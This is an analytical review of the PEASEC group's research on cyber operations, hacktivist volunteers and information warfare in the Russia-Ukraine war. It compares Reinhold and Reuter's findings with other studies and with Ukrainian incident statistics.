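# PEASEC's research on cyber operations and information warfare in the Russia-Ukraine war

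## PEASEC and its expectations of cyberwar before 2022

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a research group in the computer science department of the Technical University of Darmstadt, Germany. The group dates from 2017, and its head is Christian Reuter, a professor who also belongs to the university's department of history and social sciences. PEASEC's researchers study how information technology affects war and peace, and they had written about military activity in computer networks for years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

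Many observers expected that invasion to bring a cyberwar, meaning a war in which cyber operations play a decisive part. As far as public sources show, none followed. In a 2023 paper, the group's main study of the war in Ukraine, Thomas Reinhold and Reuter asked why the cyberwar had not happened and what its absence meant for efforts to contain one in future.

### The group and the two authors

PEASEC says it has more than 40 staff and has produced more than 500 publications. Its research ranges from cyberwar and arms control to fake news, privacy tools and the resilience of digital systems on farms and in cities, and a small part of it concerns the war in Ukraine.

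In *Computer science for peace*, a 2020 interview with hoch3 FORSCHEN, Reuter explained why computer scientists should study peace. Reuter said that scientists in the 1950s and 1960s were already asking how nuclear power could supply energy without also supplying material for bombs. This kind of research later shrank at German universities, and by 2020 only Hamburg and Darmstadt had it on a permanent basis. Software poses the same problem of dual use, meaning that one technology can serve both civilian and military ends. The problem is in one respect worse with software, because people can fairly easily adapt it to purposes its makers never intended. Reuter concluded that programmers have to think about misuse while they are still designing. The group usually starts from a social problem, studies it with the methods of empirical social research, and then builds something that might help,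 such as a browser plug-in that flags signs of fake news on Twitter.

Reinhold came to the subject partly through activism. He studied computer science and psychology in Chemnitz, and in 2015 he was the campaigner for the "Cyberpeace" campaign of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists that wants states to give up cyberweapons, according to PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*. He completed his doctorate under Reuter in 2023. This background is relevant to the war paper, which treats the containment of cyberwar as a goal and examines the war for lessons on how to reach it.

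Reinhold no longer works at PEASEC, whose staff page lists him as a former research associate (2018 to 2024). *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, an article he published in March 2026, lists him as a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). He works there in the international security department and in CNTR, an arms control research cluster that PRIF and PEASEC set up as a joint project. He has continued to collaborate with Reuter since leaving PEASEC, including on a 2026 book chapter with Jasmin Haunschild about how civil society can help secure critical infrastructure.

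### What a cyber operation involves

A cyber operation uses computers and networks to spy on, disrupt or destroy someone else's computer systems or data. Some operations require far more technical skill than others. A DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack floods a website or service with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. The attacker does not have to break into anything, and the service usually recovers once the attack stops.

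Breaking into a system is harder and generally takes a vulnerability, which is a security flaw in hardware or software, and an exploit, which is the code or method that makes use of the flaw. Reuter told hoch3 FORSCHEN that a cyberweapon is essentially a combination of the two. Because the flaw is useful to an attacker only while it remains unfixed, a state that wants to keep the weapon has a reason not to warn the manufacturer, even though this leaves everyone else who uses the product exposed.

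The payload, the part of the malicious software that does the intended work, determines what happens after the break-in. It may copy files, or it may wipe thousands of machines, as happened at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, point out that espionage and sabotage rely on similar principles and tools up to this stage. A defender who finds an intruder in a power company's network therefore may not know whether the intruder intends to spy or to cut off the electricity.

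Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, health care and telecommunications. Cyber operations against it worry governments because one failure can cause others. Hospitals and telephone exchanges, for example, need electricity.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation. Attackers routinely work through computers they have hijacked in other countries, so identifying the machine that delivers an attack is little help in identifying the people behind it. Investigators look at network addresses, encryption keys that turn up in more than one operation, the servers that control the malicious software, traces of a language in the code, and programming habits. In 2020 Reuter said that such activities generally could not be traced. Reinhold and Reuter are less pessimistic. They cite the security scholar Herb Lin, who argues that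 knowing the network of origin is sometimes enough, even if nobody finds the exact computer. They also mention the American company Mandiant, which in 2013 traced years of attacks on US organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. But forensic work is slow, and a state that wants to invoke its right of self-defence needs to know quickly whom it is defending itself against.

### From espionage to the replacement of troops

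In their 2023 paper, Reinhold and Reuter judge the war against what people had expected of cyberwar. To set out those expectations, they arrange theories of state-led cyberwar on a scale from espionage to the replacement of conventional forces.

For the espionage end, they cite the political scientist Joshua Rovner. On this view, states use cyberspace in a conflict mainly to gather information and to support planning and command. They prepare by getting into the right systems early and staying there. An intruder continually covers its tracks and avoids doing damage, since damage would reveal its presence and make it lose the source. The natural targets are systems that hold valuable information. Two intrusions that the paper mentions fit this description, one into the German parliament's internal network in 2015 and one into the German government's network in 2017 and 2018. If this view is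 right, the outbreak of war should change rather little. Operations would be about as extensive and as hard to see as in peacetime, and the public might learn of the important ones years later or never.

At the replacement end, for which the paper cites Bigelow (2019), massive cyber operations do most of the wartime damage that bombs, missiles and soldiers would otherwise do. This takes years of preparation. Planners choose their targets, break into them during peacetime and install the means to disrupt or destroy them later. They then have to maintain what they installed, because a routine software update or an alert administrator can cut off their access at any moment.

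Military computers are an obvious target for such a campaign, but they are difficult to attack because many are highly specialised and sit deep inside protected networks. Critical infrastructure is easier to attack because its systems are generally reachable over the internet and often follow publicly available industry standards. A large failure there would also limit what a government could do militarily. Reinhold and Reuter add that, even if no war follows, an intruder who only means to install something for later use can accidentally break the system, and the fault can spread to whatever depends on it. They are also concerned about attacks on the warning and control systems of nuclear weapons, where even attempting to intrude would be extremely risky.

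A war in which cyber operations largely replaced conventional force would be easy to recognise. One would expect power, telephone and data networks to fail over wide areas in the first hours, at times the attacker chose, and to keep failing as the attacker hit other targets it had prepared in advance. Ground forces would have less to do.

The scale is usable but has two weaknesses. Reinhold and Reuter do not say how many analysts held either view, so it shows a range of possibilities rather than the distribution of opinion. It also combines the question of what cyber operations are for (information or damage) with the separate question of how large a part they play in the war. An army that uses a cyber operation to disable enemy radios an hour before its tanks move is doing damage but not replacing conventional force. Such cases belong somewhere in the middle of the scale, which the paper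 describes in much less detail than the ends.

The two aims are also hard to tell apart before a war starts, because both require quiet intrusion into foreign systems in peacetime and long concealment afterwards. Russia's record before 2022 could therefore support almost any forecast. The paper finds that Russian intelligence services had been the most conspicuous actors, which points towards espionage. But Reinhold and Reuter's textbook chapter also lists the 2015 operation against Ukrainian energy companies, which was blamed on Russia and by their figure left around 700,000 residents without power for several hours. Many analysts concluded that Russia had comprehensive military cyber capabilities. Two months into the war, Schulze (2022) recalled in *Cyber-Operationen im Kontext des Russland-Ukraine-Krieges 2022* that some had feared an invasion would come with attacks that cut off electricity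 or communications.

Most cyberwar scenarios before 2022 involved soldiers and intelligence officers. Volunteers and criminal groups had received much less attention in the debate on wars between states, and Reinhold and Reuter count their involvement among the war's surprises.

### What PEASEC itself had forecast

In *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, first published in 2019 in a textbook that Reuter edited, Reinhold and Reuter predicted that an all-destructive cyberwar would probably never happen. They expected states to add cyberweapons to their arsenals and use them mainly alongside conventional weapons. On the later scale, this view falls in the middle, far from the idea that cyberweapons would replace troops.

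They gave growing international dependency as the reason. They do not spell the argument out, but presumably a state that relies on the same networks, products and trade as everyone else has little to gain from wrecking them. This is a better reason to doubt a worldwide catastrophe than a regional one. Dependency gives Russia a motive not to bring down the internet, but much less of a motive to spare the Ukrainian power grid. Past experience also gives the chapter some support. Cyberattacks between states had rarely led to open conflict, and governments had mostly handled them as they handle espionage, through diplomacy and sanctions.

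The same chapter opens with FIfF's case for outlawing cyberweapons, including the claim that switching off a country's critical infrastructure would be as devastating as a conventional attack. It also cites a United Nations study that counted at least 47 states with military cyber programmes in 2013, ten of them nominally offensive. The chapter evidently treats the worst case as improbable but the military build-up as dangerous.

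Reinhold and Reuter revised the chapter for the textbook's second edition in 2024, after two years of war. They kept the forecast almost word for word, but called it "a relatively weak reassurance" and added a warning that cyber conflicts risk spilling over into conventional wars. The warning is a little odd as a response to Ukraine, where the conventional invasion did not grow out of a cyber conflict.

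Soon after the invasion began, PEASEC published a short statement in German on its website that was darker in tone than the chapter. PEASEC wrote that cyberattacks were becoming normal before and during conventional fighting, and that the attackers were hitting civilian systems that international law is supposed to protect. It also warned that attacks in Ukraine could quickly and unintentionally endanger systems elsewhere in Europe, including Germany, because computer systems are connected worldwide.

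Stuxnet was a precedent for this second worry. The American and Israeli malware sabotaged an Iranian uranium plant, but it also turned up in inactive form on tens of thousands of computers around the world. The statement mentions no specific incident and gives no probabilities, so later events can hardly refute it. The attack on the KA-SAT satellite network at the start of the invasion did damage equipment outside Ukraine, though Reinhold and Reuter later judged that the attackers must have known it would.

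The 2019 text treated interdependence as the reason to expect restraint, while the 2022 text treated it as the way harm might reach Germany. The two claims are compatible, because shared dependence may discourage a deliberate catastrophe without preventing an accident.

Researchers thought an open Russian cyberattack on EU states, including Germany, rather unlikely at that point, according to *When the internet becomes a battlefield*, emergenCITY's report on Reuter's press interviews. Reuter, who belongs to that research centre, was concerned that patriotic hackers might act independently to avenge Western sanctions, and he wanted close monitoring so that defenders could step in quickly.

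The statement ends with what computer scientists could contribute: early warning systems for crises, means of emergency communication, and arms control measures for cyberspace. PEASEC was already working on such arms control measures, and that work shaped the questions Reinhold and Reuter asked about the war.

### How the 2023 paper reaches its findings

The paper appeared in German in the *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, a journal of peace and conflict studies, and Reinhold included an English translation in his dissertation. The translation is ten pages long, and about half of it is conclusions about future wars and international rules. The paper presents the scale, compares it with the information available on cyber operations in the war, offers explanations for the gap, and then discusses policy.

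They relied on public information, mainly press reports, think tank analyses and technology company publications, most of it from 2022. They wrote within about a year of the invasion. They did not assemble a dataset of incidents or work through a fixed list of cases, so they could not determine how often Russia attacked, how often it failed, or whether the rate rose or fell. Reinhold has conceded that public sources of this kind are hard to verify, often lack technical detail and sometimes serve one side's interests.

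These limits matter more for some claims than for others. A government cannot hide a nationwide blackout or a collapse of the telephone network, so a year of press coverage is good enough evidence that no campaign of that sort replaced the Russian army. Successful espionage leaves few public traces, and a paper built on public sources will tend to miss it, so the lack of public reports is almost no evidence of how much took place. The limits weaken Reinhold and Reuter's explanations even further, because explaining why Russia did not do more requires claims about what Russian commanders planned and believed. Reinhold and Reuter had no access to either, so they reasoned backwards from how the invasion went, using "presumably" and "probably" at the critical steps.

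## The KA-SAT attack and the limits of Russia's cyber campaign

Reinhold and Reuter discuss the attack on KA-SAT in more detail than any other operation. KA-SAT is a satellite internet service of the American company Viasat, with thousands of customers across Europe, including the Ukrainian military. On the morning of 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers from Russian military intelligence used manipulated software to disable the modems that link those customers to the satellite. Soesanto and Gajos (2025), in *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine*, put the number of modems at 30,000.

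Unlike a DDoS attack, the operation ruined equipment that was expensive to replace. Much of the damage was outside Ukraine. The German wind turbine manufacturer Enercon lost contact with thousands of turbines, as Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, recounts in the German politics journal APuZ (2023).

Reinhold and Reuter infer that the attack took months to prepare, because the attackers first had to get into the provider's network, analyse the technology, write malicious code for that particular equipment and set up a way to deliver it. The inference looks sound and may be too cautious, since Maschmeyer thinks the work probably took at least a year.

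Reinhold and Reuter also conclude that the attackers accepted the damage abroad, because anyone who had studied the network this closely must have known that it served other countries. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty (2022), in *Goodbye Cyberwar*, instead write that the disruption spread uncontrollably. Their reading is probably weaker, since the victims they mention were all customers of the one service the attackers had chosen. But even if the attackers foresaw the damage abroad, they may have had no practical way to spare customers outside Ukraine.

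### The effect on Ukrainian military communications

Reinhold and Reuter also say, on poor evidence, that the attack significantly limited the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate and that only quick help from Starlink, another satellite internet service, made up for the loss.

Much of the confusion goes back to Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official who spoke in March 2022 of "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Most people took this to mean military communications, but by September he was saying that the attack had done the army little harm. The explanation, which the American military communications association AFCEA repeats, is that Ukrainian forces mainly used wired connections and kept satellite links as a second channel.

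Matthias Schulze and Mika Kerttunen note in *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023), published by the German foreign policy institute SWP, that Ukraine had an obvious interest in playing down the damage. They nevertheless conclude that the attack worked technically but failed to hamper Ukrainian command. Maschmeyer argues that the much weaker Ukrainian army could hardly have held out as well as it did if it had suffered a large communications failure. This is a good argument against a general collapse, but particular units may still have had trouble in the first days.

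Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made front-line communications worse, at a time when ordinary radio jamming was already helping Russian forces around Kyiv. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Zhora's correction was public months before Reinhold and Reuter's paper appeared, so they should have softened the claim. The Starlink claim depends on it, because an army that still had its wired connections had other ways to make up for the loss.

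### Why no larger campaign followed

Russian hackers kept attacking after the first day. They released several wipers, programs that delete a computer's data, and in April 2022 they tried to cause a blackout. But according to Bateman, the number, impact and novelty of Russia's disruptive operations fell steeply within weeks, though they remained far more frequent than before the war. Apart from the volunteer hackers who may have kept Russian specialists busy at home, Reinhold and Reuter offer five explanations.

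Analysts largely agree that Moscow expected a short, fierce war and a quick Ukrainian defeat. Reinhold and Reuter add that Russia therefore probably had few cyber operations prepared for later, and no plan for coordinating its cyber units with the army once the invasion stalled. They infer this from how little happened, but some technical evidence supports it. HermeticWiper, which disabled a few hundred Ukrainian government systems around the start of the invasion, seems to have taken only about two months to prepare, and Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty describe the operations of early 2022 as rushed and in some cases botched.

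Russia may also have run short of people. Bateman estimates that it could keep up a militarily useful pace for weeks at most, and it maintained or even increased its cyber activity against other countries at the same time. Soesanto and Gajos similarly argue that Russia has to keep hackers working on North America, Western Europe and Central Asia, while Ukraine can concentrate on Russia. If they are right, better planning would have improved Russia's results only to a limited extent.

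The comparison with missiles has much better support. Reinhold and Reuter argue that once secrecy no longer matters, a commander who wants to destroy a building will prefer a missile to a cyberattack, because it is quicker to arrange and its effect is easier to predict. In April 2022, for example, attackers tried to cause a blackout with Industroyer2, a new version of the malware that had cut power in Kyiv in 2016, but defenders disabled it before its timer ran out. Schulze and Kerttunen contrast this failure, which probably wasted years of development, with the conventional bombing that shut down more than 40 per cent of Ukraine's power grid.

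They also explain why the disadvantage grows as a war goes on. Malware works only on the system its makers wrote it for, so even a changed setting can make it useless. Some malware needs a live connection to its operators, which may be impossible near a front where both sides are jamming signals. The attackers also have to replace whatever access they lose, while the defenders are on alert.

Another of Reinhold and Reuter's explanations is Ukraine's resilience, which is well documented. They point to foreign technical help and to the country's many small, regional internet providers, which meant that no single failure could cut off everyone. Ukrainian agencies moved government data to cloud servers abroad and restored some wiped networks within hours. It is much harder to say how much each measure contributed, because they all operated together.

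Having many internet providers did not protect everyone in Ukraine from outages, either. On 28 March 2022, most customers of the national provider Ukrtelecom lost their internet connection for 15 hours. In December 2023, Russian hackers took down Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom company. This followed a year in which destructive operations hit at least 11 internet providers, according to *SSSCIP chief*, an interview by Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA.

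Reinhold and Reuter then ask why Russia did not attack everything it could reach, or release malware that spreads by itself. Such malware could have reached other countries, including Russia, and using it would have revealed security flaws that Russia wanted to keep for better targets. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya badly damaged the Ukrainian economy, then spread around the world and hit Russian companies too.

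The idea that this memory restrained anyone in 2022 is a guess. The design of the wipers fits it, since HermeticWiper spread automatically only within local networks and the earlier WhisperGate needed hackers to break into each system by hand. But the KA-SAT attackers showed that they would tolerate damage abroad. The worry about using up secret flaws cannot explain much of the restraint either, because Reinhold and Reuter themselves say that attackers can usually get into critical infrastructure through known flaws.

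Their remaining explanation is that a large attack on Ukrainian networks would also have cut off Russian soldiers, who reportedly had such poor equipment that they used private phones on those networks. The claim that this dependence influenced Russian decisions is an inference. The Ukrtelecom outage came while Russian troops were still fighting in the country, so any wish to protect the networks was limited.

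### Russian mistakes or built-in limits

Reinhold and Reuter conclude that cyber operations played a small part mostly because of the particular situation and Russian planning failures and misjudgements, and only to a limited extent because of any general lack of military value. They expect other states to study Russia's mistakes and do better.

Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty think the limits are permanent. They argue that attackers face a trilemma between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from planning to effect, intensity is the size and severity of the effect, and control is the attacker's ability to steer it. An attacker can improve one only by giving up some of the others. The trade-off arises because attackers have to work inside systems that other people built and run. They must find a flaw, learn how the system behaves and make it do something its designers never intended,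 without the owner noticing. If they hurry, they have to settle for something simple or risk unexpected results.

Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty argue from the record of past attacks that cyber operations are "either too slow, too weak, or too volatile" to matter much in war. The attacks fit this description fairly well. DDoS attacks and website defacements were quick but weak. The KA-SAT attack had a stronger effect, but it took a long time and damaged systems across Europe. The 2016 blackout in Kyiv lasted 75 minutes, and the destructive component of the attack failed. NotPetya did enormous damage, but they regard its worldwide spread as an accident.

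But how much an attacker can achieve also depends on skill, money and the state of the defences, and a rich, patient attacker may get acceptable results on all three sides of the trade-off. Slowness also matters less to the side that starts the war, because it chooses the date and can spend the preceding year preparing, though it matters a great deal in the second month, when the plan has failed and commanders need new operations.

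The Ukrtelecom outage is a harder case for the trilemma than Maschmeyer allows. The attack took about a month to prepare and caused serious disruption. Maschmeyer replies that the hackers did not escape the trade-off, because the invasion had created the weakness they used. Part of the company's infrastructure lay in territory that Russia had captured, and the Russians pressured an employee there into giving up access credentials. This is a fair description, but the outage is also an example of soldiers making a cyber operation easier, the kind of cooperation that Reinhold and Reuter expect armies to develop.

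Their evidence supports a more mixed conclusion than the one they draw, because at least two of their explanations have little to do with Russian mistakes. Any army would find a missile more predictable than malware, and self-spreading malware is dangerous whoever releases it. Ukraine's good defences were not a Russian mistake either, although Russia did err in underestimating them.

Schulze and Kerttunen write that coordinating cyber and conventional operations is hard but not impossible, and that another state could learn from Russia's failure before the next major war. They also think cyber operations will always take a lot of time, depend on the particular target and sometimes fail against an active defender.

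Bateman likewise blames both the circumstances of this war and general features of cyberspace, but he is more sceptical about how much a competent attacker would gain. He thinks Russia's cyber operations might not have had much more military value even if several of the factors against it had been reversed. The United States and Israel have used cyber operations to help strike important targets, but mostly in narrow, carefully prepared cases. For a long war, a state might need a cyber force many times larger than its peacetime one. Bateman suggests that a state without one could launch short waves of attacks, closely coordinated with conventional strikes, and pause between them to rebuild.

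Generalising from Russia calls for some caution. Levite (2023), in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, finds profound differences between the Russian and American approaches, including in their aims and their attitude to collateral damage. Nobody can tell from one war alone whether the attacks were weak or the defence was strong. The researchers cited here all accept that cyber operations are useful for espionage, and none expects them to replace an army. They disagree about how much a better organised state could gain from disruption, particularly after its opening attack.

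### What the Ukrainian incident counts measure

The longest series of figures on the campaign comes from CERT-UA, the government computer emergency response team within Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). The figures up to 2024 are from SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations*, and those for 2025 are sums of the half-year figures in its *Cyber Threats*.

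| Year | All registered incidents | Rated critical or high | Share rated critical or high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 1,350 | 403 | 30% |
| 2022 | 2,194 | 1,048 | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,543 | 367 | 14% |
| 2024 | 4,315 | 59 | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 5,927 | 12 | 0.2% |

Total incidents nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, while serious ones fell by 94 per cent. The number of serious incidents in 2024 was also far below that in 2021, so the decline is not just a return to normal after an exceptional year.

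Anisimova and Rundin (2026), in *Antagonistic Information Threats*, attribute the decline to years of spending on defence. SSSCIP, too, credits better monitoring and help from partners. Both are probably right to some extent, but the attackers' aims also changed. According to SSSCIP's head, Oleksandr Potii, Russian groups moved in 2024 from publicised attacks to covert intelligence gathering, trying to stay hidden for as long as possible. Spying that leaves systems running is less likely to cause a serious incident than wiping a ministry's computers. The fall in serious incidents therefore doesn't by itself show whether Russian hackers had become less able to do damage or less interested in doing it.

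The rising total is also hard to interpret. CERT-UA counts only the incidents that it or its partners notice, and SSSCIP attributes part of the increase in malware infections in late 2024 to better visibility. Another SSSCIP unit, the State Cyber Protection Center, replaced its detection tools that year and warned that its monitoring figures were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The center found almost the same number of incidents in 2024 as in 2023, while CERT-UA's count rose by nearly 70 per cent.

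SSSCIP does not count cases that other cyber centres register, and it warns that a recent fall in recorded attacks on the defence sector is misleading because military units deal with many incidents themselves. The security service, the SBU, keeps its own tally. ArmyInform's *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the SBU repelled over 3,000 attacks in 2025. Adding the two agencies' figures would make little sense without knowing how far they overlap.

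A count also gives every incident in a category the same weight. SSSCIP recorded a single critical incident in the second half of 2024. That December, hackers shut down 14 state registries, which held up property sales, customs clearance, passports and border crossings. SSSCIP considers this attack as damaging as the one on Kyivstar. If it was the one critical incident, as seems likely, the low count obscures one of the most disruptive operations of the war.

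The series is still good evidence that Russian activity continued year after year and that serious incidents within CERT-UA's remit became rarer. It cannot show whether Ukrainian defence or Russian choice caused that decline, and it contains almost no information about the military value of stolen data.

### Closer integration with conventional forces

Reinhold and Reuter predicted that armies would connect cyber operations more directly with conventional fighting. They expected these operations to support tactical manoeuvres, especially by disrupting communications and supplies, and to keep up pressure throughout a war. They also expected espionage to become more important. Their prediction was about future conflicts, so it can be only partly tested against the later years of this war.

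The best evidence on disruption concerns electricity. SSSCIP says that Russian hackers coordinate their attacks on the energy sector with mass missile strikes, and that the intrusions often come shortly before the missiles. Anisimova and Rundin repeat the finding, but their source is also SSSCIP. SSSCIP withholds many details of its investigations to avoid helping the attackers, which makes the degree of coordination hard to check. Two campaigns against the same power system will sometimes coincide by chance. An operation against an energy company can now take six to eight months, so hackers can support a particular missile strike only if they already have access and have held it in reserve.

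There is more evidence for closer integration through espionage. CERT-UA registered 276 incidents in the military sector in the first half of 2024 and 502 in the second. The attackers targeted soldiers' computers that held information on the front and tried to get into the systems that show commanders where forces are. In the second half of 2025, some Russian groups phoned their targets in fluent Ukrainian and won their trust before sending a malicious file. In RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*, Potii describes a further shift in 2025 towards spying on the military and the defence industry, and says Russia often used quantity to make up for a lack of quality.

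In *Cyberkrieg in der Ukraine*, a Percepticon podcast episode on the war up to 2024, Schulze describes a similar change from attacks meant to attract attention to support for conventional forces, including finding targets for artillery. He still sees cyber operations only as support in a war of attrition that drones and artillery dominate. His account fits the espionage part of Reinhold and Reuter's forecast well. Much less evidence supports their expectation that armies would use cyber operations to open the way for an advance.

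In May 2025, the pro-Russian group KillNet allegedly broke into a Finnish-made system that Ukrainian forces use, copied the locations of tens of thousands of drones and passed them to a Russian reconnaissance brigade, which then attacked. If true, this would be the most direct link between hacking and killing on the battlefield. Soesanto and Gajos report the claim but could not establish whether the break-in happened. When they wrote, neither the manufacturer nor the Ukrainian armed forces had commented.

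## Volunteer hackers, hacktivists and disinformation

KillNet is one of the war's many hacktivist groups, which hack for a political cause but are not part of a state's forces. After Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014, activists hacked mostly to protest or publicise a cause. In 2022 such groups openly took sides in a war between two states, which Reinhold and Reuter regard as new. They argue, on thin evidence, that the volunteers kept Russian specialists busy at home and that leaks of stolen documents weakened Moscow's control of information.

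### The groups on each side

The best known group on Ukraine's side is the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer force that formed in response to a government appeal in February 2022 and attacks Russian online services. Reinhold and Reuter also mention Anonymous, a loose international movement without a hierarchy, and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, hackers who oppose the government in Minsk. Reinhold and Reuter describe both as semi-organised and say they attacked Russian systems on a massive scale.

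They see some very powerful groups on the Russian side, several previously known for ordinary crime, that joined Russia's cause when the war began. They add that the Russian state had long been suspected of steering "patriotic" hackers who appeared to act on their own. They do not name any pro-Russian group or describe any one group's operations in detail.

Their explanation of how volunteers can become relevant so quickly is more useful. Hacking requires no specifically military skills or tools. Groups like Anonymous have often targeted public authorities, businesses and the media, whose websites are open to everyone and run on ordinary software, so the attackers need no secret intelligence. They mostly want to send a message, so if one website proves too difficult, they can attack another. A military planner who needs a particular radio network to fail at a particular hour cannot switch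 targets like this.

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, describe how the IT Army works. Its public Telegram channel had more than 230,000 subscribers, but this is a poor guide to the number of attackers, since anyone could follow the channel for news. On most days the organisers posted new lists, in Ukrainian and English, of Russian targets, including banks, businesses, government bodies and logistics companies. They also supplied guides and software. One program carried out DDoS attacks from a volunteer's own computer, another fetched the day's targets automatically, and a third let people lend the IT Army their cloud computing accounts.

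### Who called up the IT Army and who directs it

Reinhold and Reuter write that the IT Army answered a call from President Zelensky. Vu and colleagues attribute the call only to the Ukrainian government, and Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister at the time, made it publicly. Reinhold and Reuter's slip does not affect their argument, because a minister's appeal also makes the force a government project.

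Their other statement, that Ukraine integrated the IT Army into its military planning, matters more. The Center for Security Studies' *The IT Army of Ukraine* (2022), a report from ETH Zurich, distinguishes two parts. One is the open call to join DDoS attacks, mainly on civilian targets. The other is an in-house team, probably of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff, that had been trying increasingly complex operations against selected Russian targets. The two most likely belonged to a single hierarchy.

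Integration is therefore plausible for the in-house team, but much less so for the thousands of people running a DDoS program at home. Officials in Kyiv had discussed a volunteer force for years, but they set this one up hurriedly and without a tested plan, and Ukraine had no military cyber command to direct it. A published list of banks also doesn't suggest that anyone timed the attacks to help troops at the front. Reinhold and Reuter offer no separate evidence on this point and would have done better to limit the claim to the professionals.

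### Did the volunteers tie down Russian specialists?

Reinhold and Reuter think the attacks probably forced Russia to use specialists, particularly from the military and the intelligence services, to protect the state, the administration and large companies. These specialists were then unavailable for operations against Ukraine. They also say that pro-Russian hackers were busy fighting other hackers, and that leaks put some pro-Russian groups out of action entirely.

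They do not measure any of this, though Vu and colleagues at least measured the attacks, from two months before the invasion to four months after it. They collected about 281,000 reports of website defacement, in which an intruder changes how a site looks, from archives where defacers show off their work, and kept about 228,000 after removing duplicates and doubtful entries. They also used records of 1.7 million DDoS attacks, 441 announcements from the IT Army's channel with about 58,000 replies, and interviews with people who had defaced Russian or Ukrainian sites.

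Russian websites' share of recorded defacements rose from 0.75 per cent on 23 February 2022 to 15.36 per cent the next day, when the invasion began. But the attackers mostly picked random sites with Russian or Ukrainian addresses, not critical infrastructure, and they lost interest within a few weeks. Sites on the IT Army's lists often suffered DDoS attacks but were seldom defaced. Vu and colleagues conclude that civilian volunteers played a minor and short-lived part, which was unlikely to grow.

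Their DDoS data comes from decoy servers that detect only reflected attacks, in which the attacker forges the victim's address and tricks other computers into sending their replies there. The servers would not detect a program that sends traffic straight to a Russian bank, so the IT Army could have kept up its own attacks while interest among ordinary cybercriminals collapsed. The study also leaves out state operations and data leaks, so it provides little evidence about the in-house team. Its data ends in June 2022, but KillNet's alleged break-in of May 2025 suggests that pro-Russian hacktivism, at least, did not die out.

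Even a large number of DDoS attacks would not show that they distracted Russian intelligence officers from breaking into Ukrainian ministries. When a bank's website is attacked, the bank's own administrators or a company that filters traffic normally keep it running. The IT Army has claimed that the operators of many important Russian websites bought extra protection and that some blocked visitors from abroad. If so, the attacks cost Russian organisations money and caused them trouble, but neither measure requires military hackers.

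The timing also weakens the claim that volunteers held Russia back by keeping its best hackers busy defending Russian networks. Bateman found that Russia's disruptive operations against Ukraine declined within weeks of the invasion, while its cyber activity against other countries stayed level or increased. If its best hackers had been tied up in defence, Russia would presumably have cut back in other countries as well. Its operations against Ukraine should also have picked up again once most of the volunteers lost interest. Russia probably did divert some specialists to protect its own ministries, but that is unlikely to explain much of what it failed to do in Ukraine.

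### Leaks and Moscow's control of information

In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal confidential data and publish it for political effect. Reinhold and Reuter assume that the many leaks from Russian state bodies and companies, together with attacks on news sites, helped undermine Moscow's restrictive information policy. In their view, the leaks pressured the government to explain itself at home and forced it into harsh measures such as banning large international social media platforms.

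The ban is weak evidence for this. The Russian government had reasons unrelated to the leaks to block foreign platforms, because Russians could use them to read about the invasion and criticise it. Vu and colleagues note that Russia had been blocking news and anti-war sites since the start of the war. A ban also gives a government more control over what its citizens see, unless they get around it. If the leaks did provoke the ban, they may have reduced Russians' access to outside information.

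A leak can weaken censorship only if people inside Russia hear about it and believe it. A large archive of company emails may be valuable to foreign journalists but reach hardly anyone in a Russian provincial town. Anonymous also attacked state television channels, which gave it a chance of reaching the domestic audience directly. Reinhold and Reuter did not examine which leaks Russian media picked up, whether officials felt obliged to respond, or whether opinions changed, all of which they would have needed to know to test their claim.

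Reinhold and Reuter are more convincing about Ukraine. They suggest that the DDoS attacks on Ukrainian government websites and the KA-SAT attack were partly meant to stop information from getting out. But most of Ukraine's networks kept working, and the government and ordinary citizens could show the world the war in unprecedented detail. That probably did more to challenge the Russian version of events than any stolen document, although Reinhold and Reuter do not compare the two.

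They expect volunteers to appear in future wars too, especially in lopsided conflicts where friend and foe are easy to tell apart, and they think governments will easily recruit them and build them into state structures. Ukraine's experience supports the prediction about recruitment. A government can evidently attract volunteers within days, but keeping them engaged is harder, and making them useful to an army is harder still.

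### A volunteer force for defence

Volunteers can repair systems as well as attack them. *Harnessing volunteers in cybersecurity and defence under international law* lists activities from education and security support to open-source intelligence and offensive operations. The IT Army is at the offensive end, while the Cyber Unit of the Estonian Defence League is purely defensive and is an established part of the country's military structures. The Center for Security Studies notes that the Estonian unit's example influenced the early discussions in Kyiv.

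Germany relies on volunteers to respond to floods and fires but has few people it could call on after a large cyber incident. In *Dual-use in volunteer operations?* (2023), PEASEC's Jasmin Haunschild, Leon Jung and Christian Reuter interviewed 11 computer science students, as potential recruits, about a volunteer force to fill this gap. They asked about the ethics of such a force and what would make the students more or less likely to join, then grouped the answers by theme.

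The students were largely unaware of the dilemmas they might face over vulnerabilities and national security interests. For example, a volunteer helping a waterworks after an attack might discover an unknown flaw in its control software, and an intelligence service might keep the flaw secret and use it against someone else. The volunteer would then be contributing to an offensive operation, possibly without knowing it. Haunschild, Jung and Reuter therefore discuss ethical guidelines.

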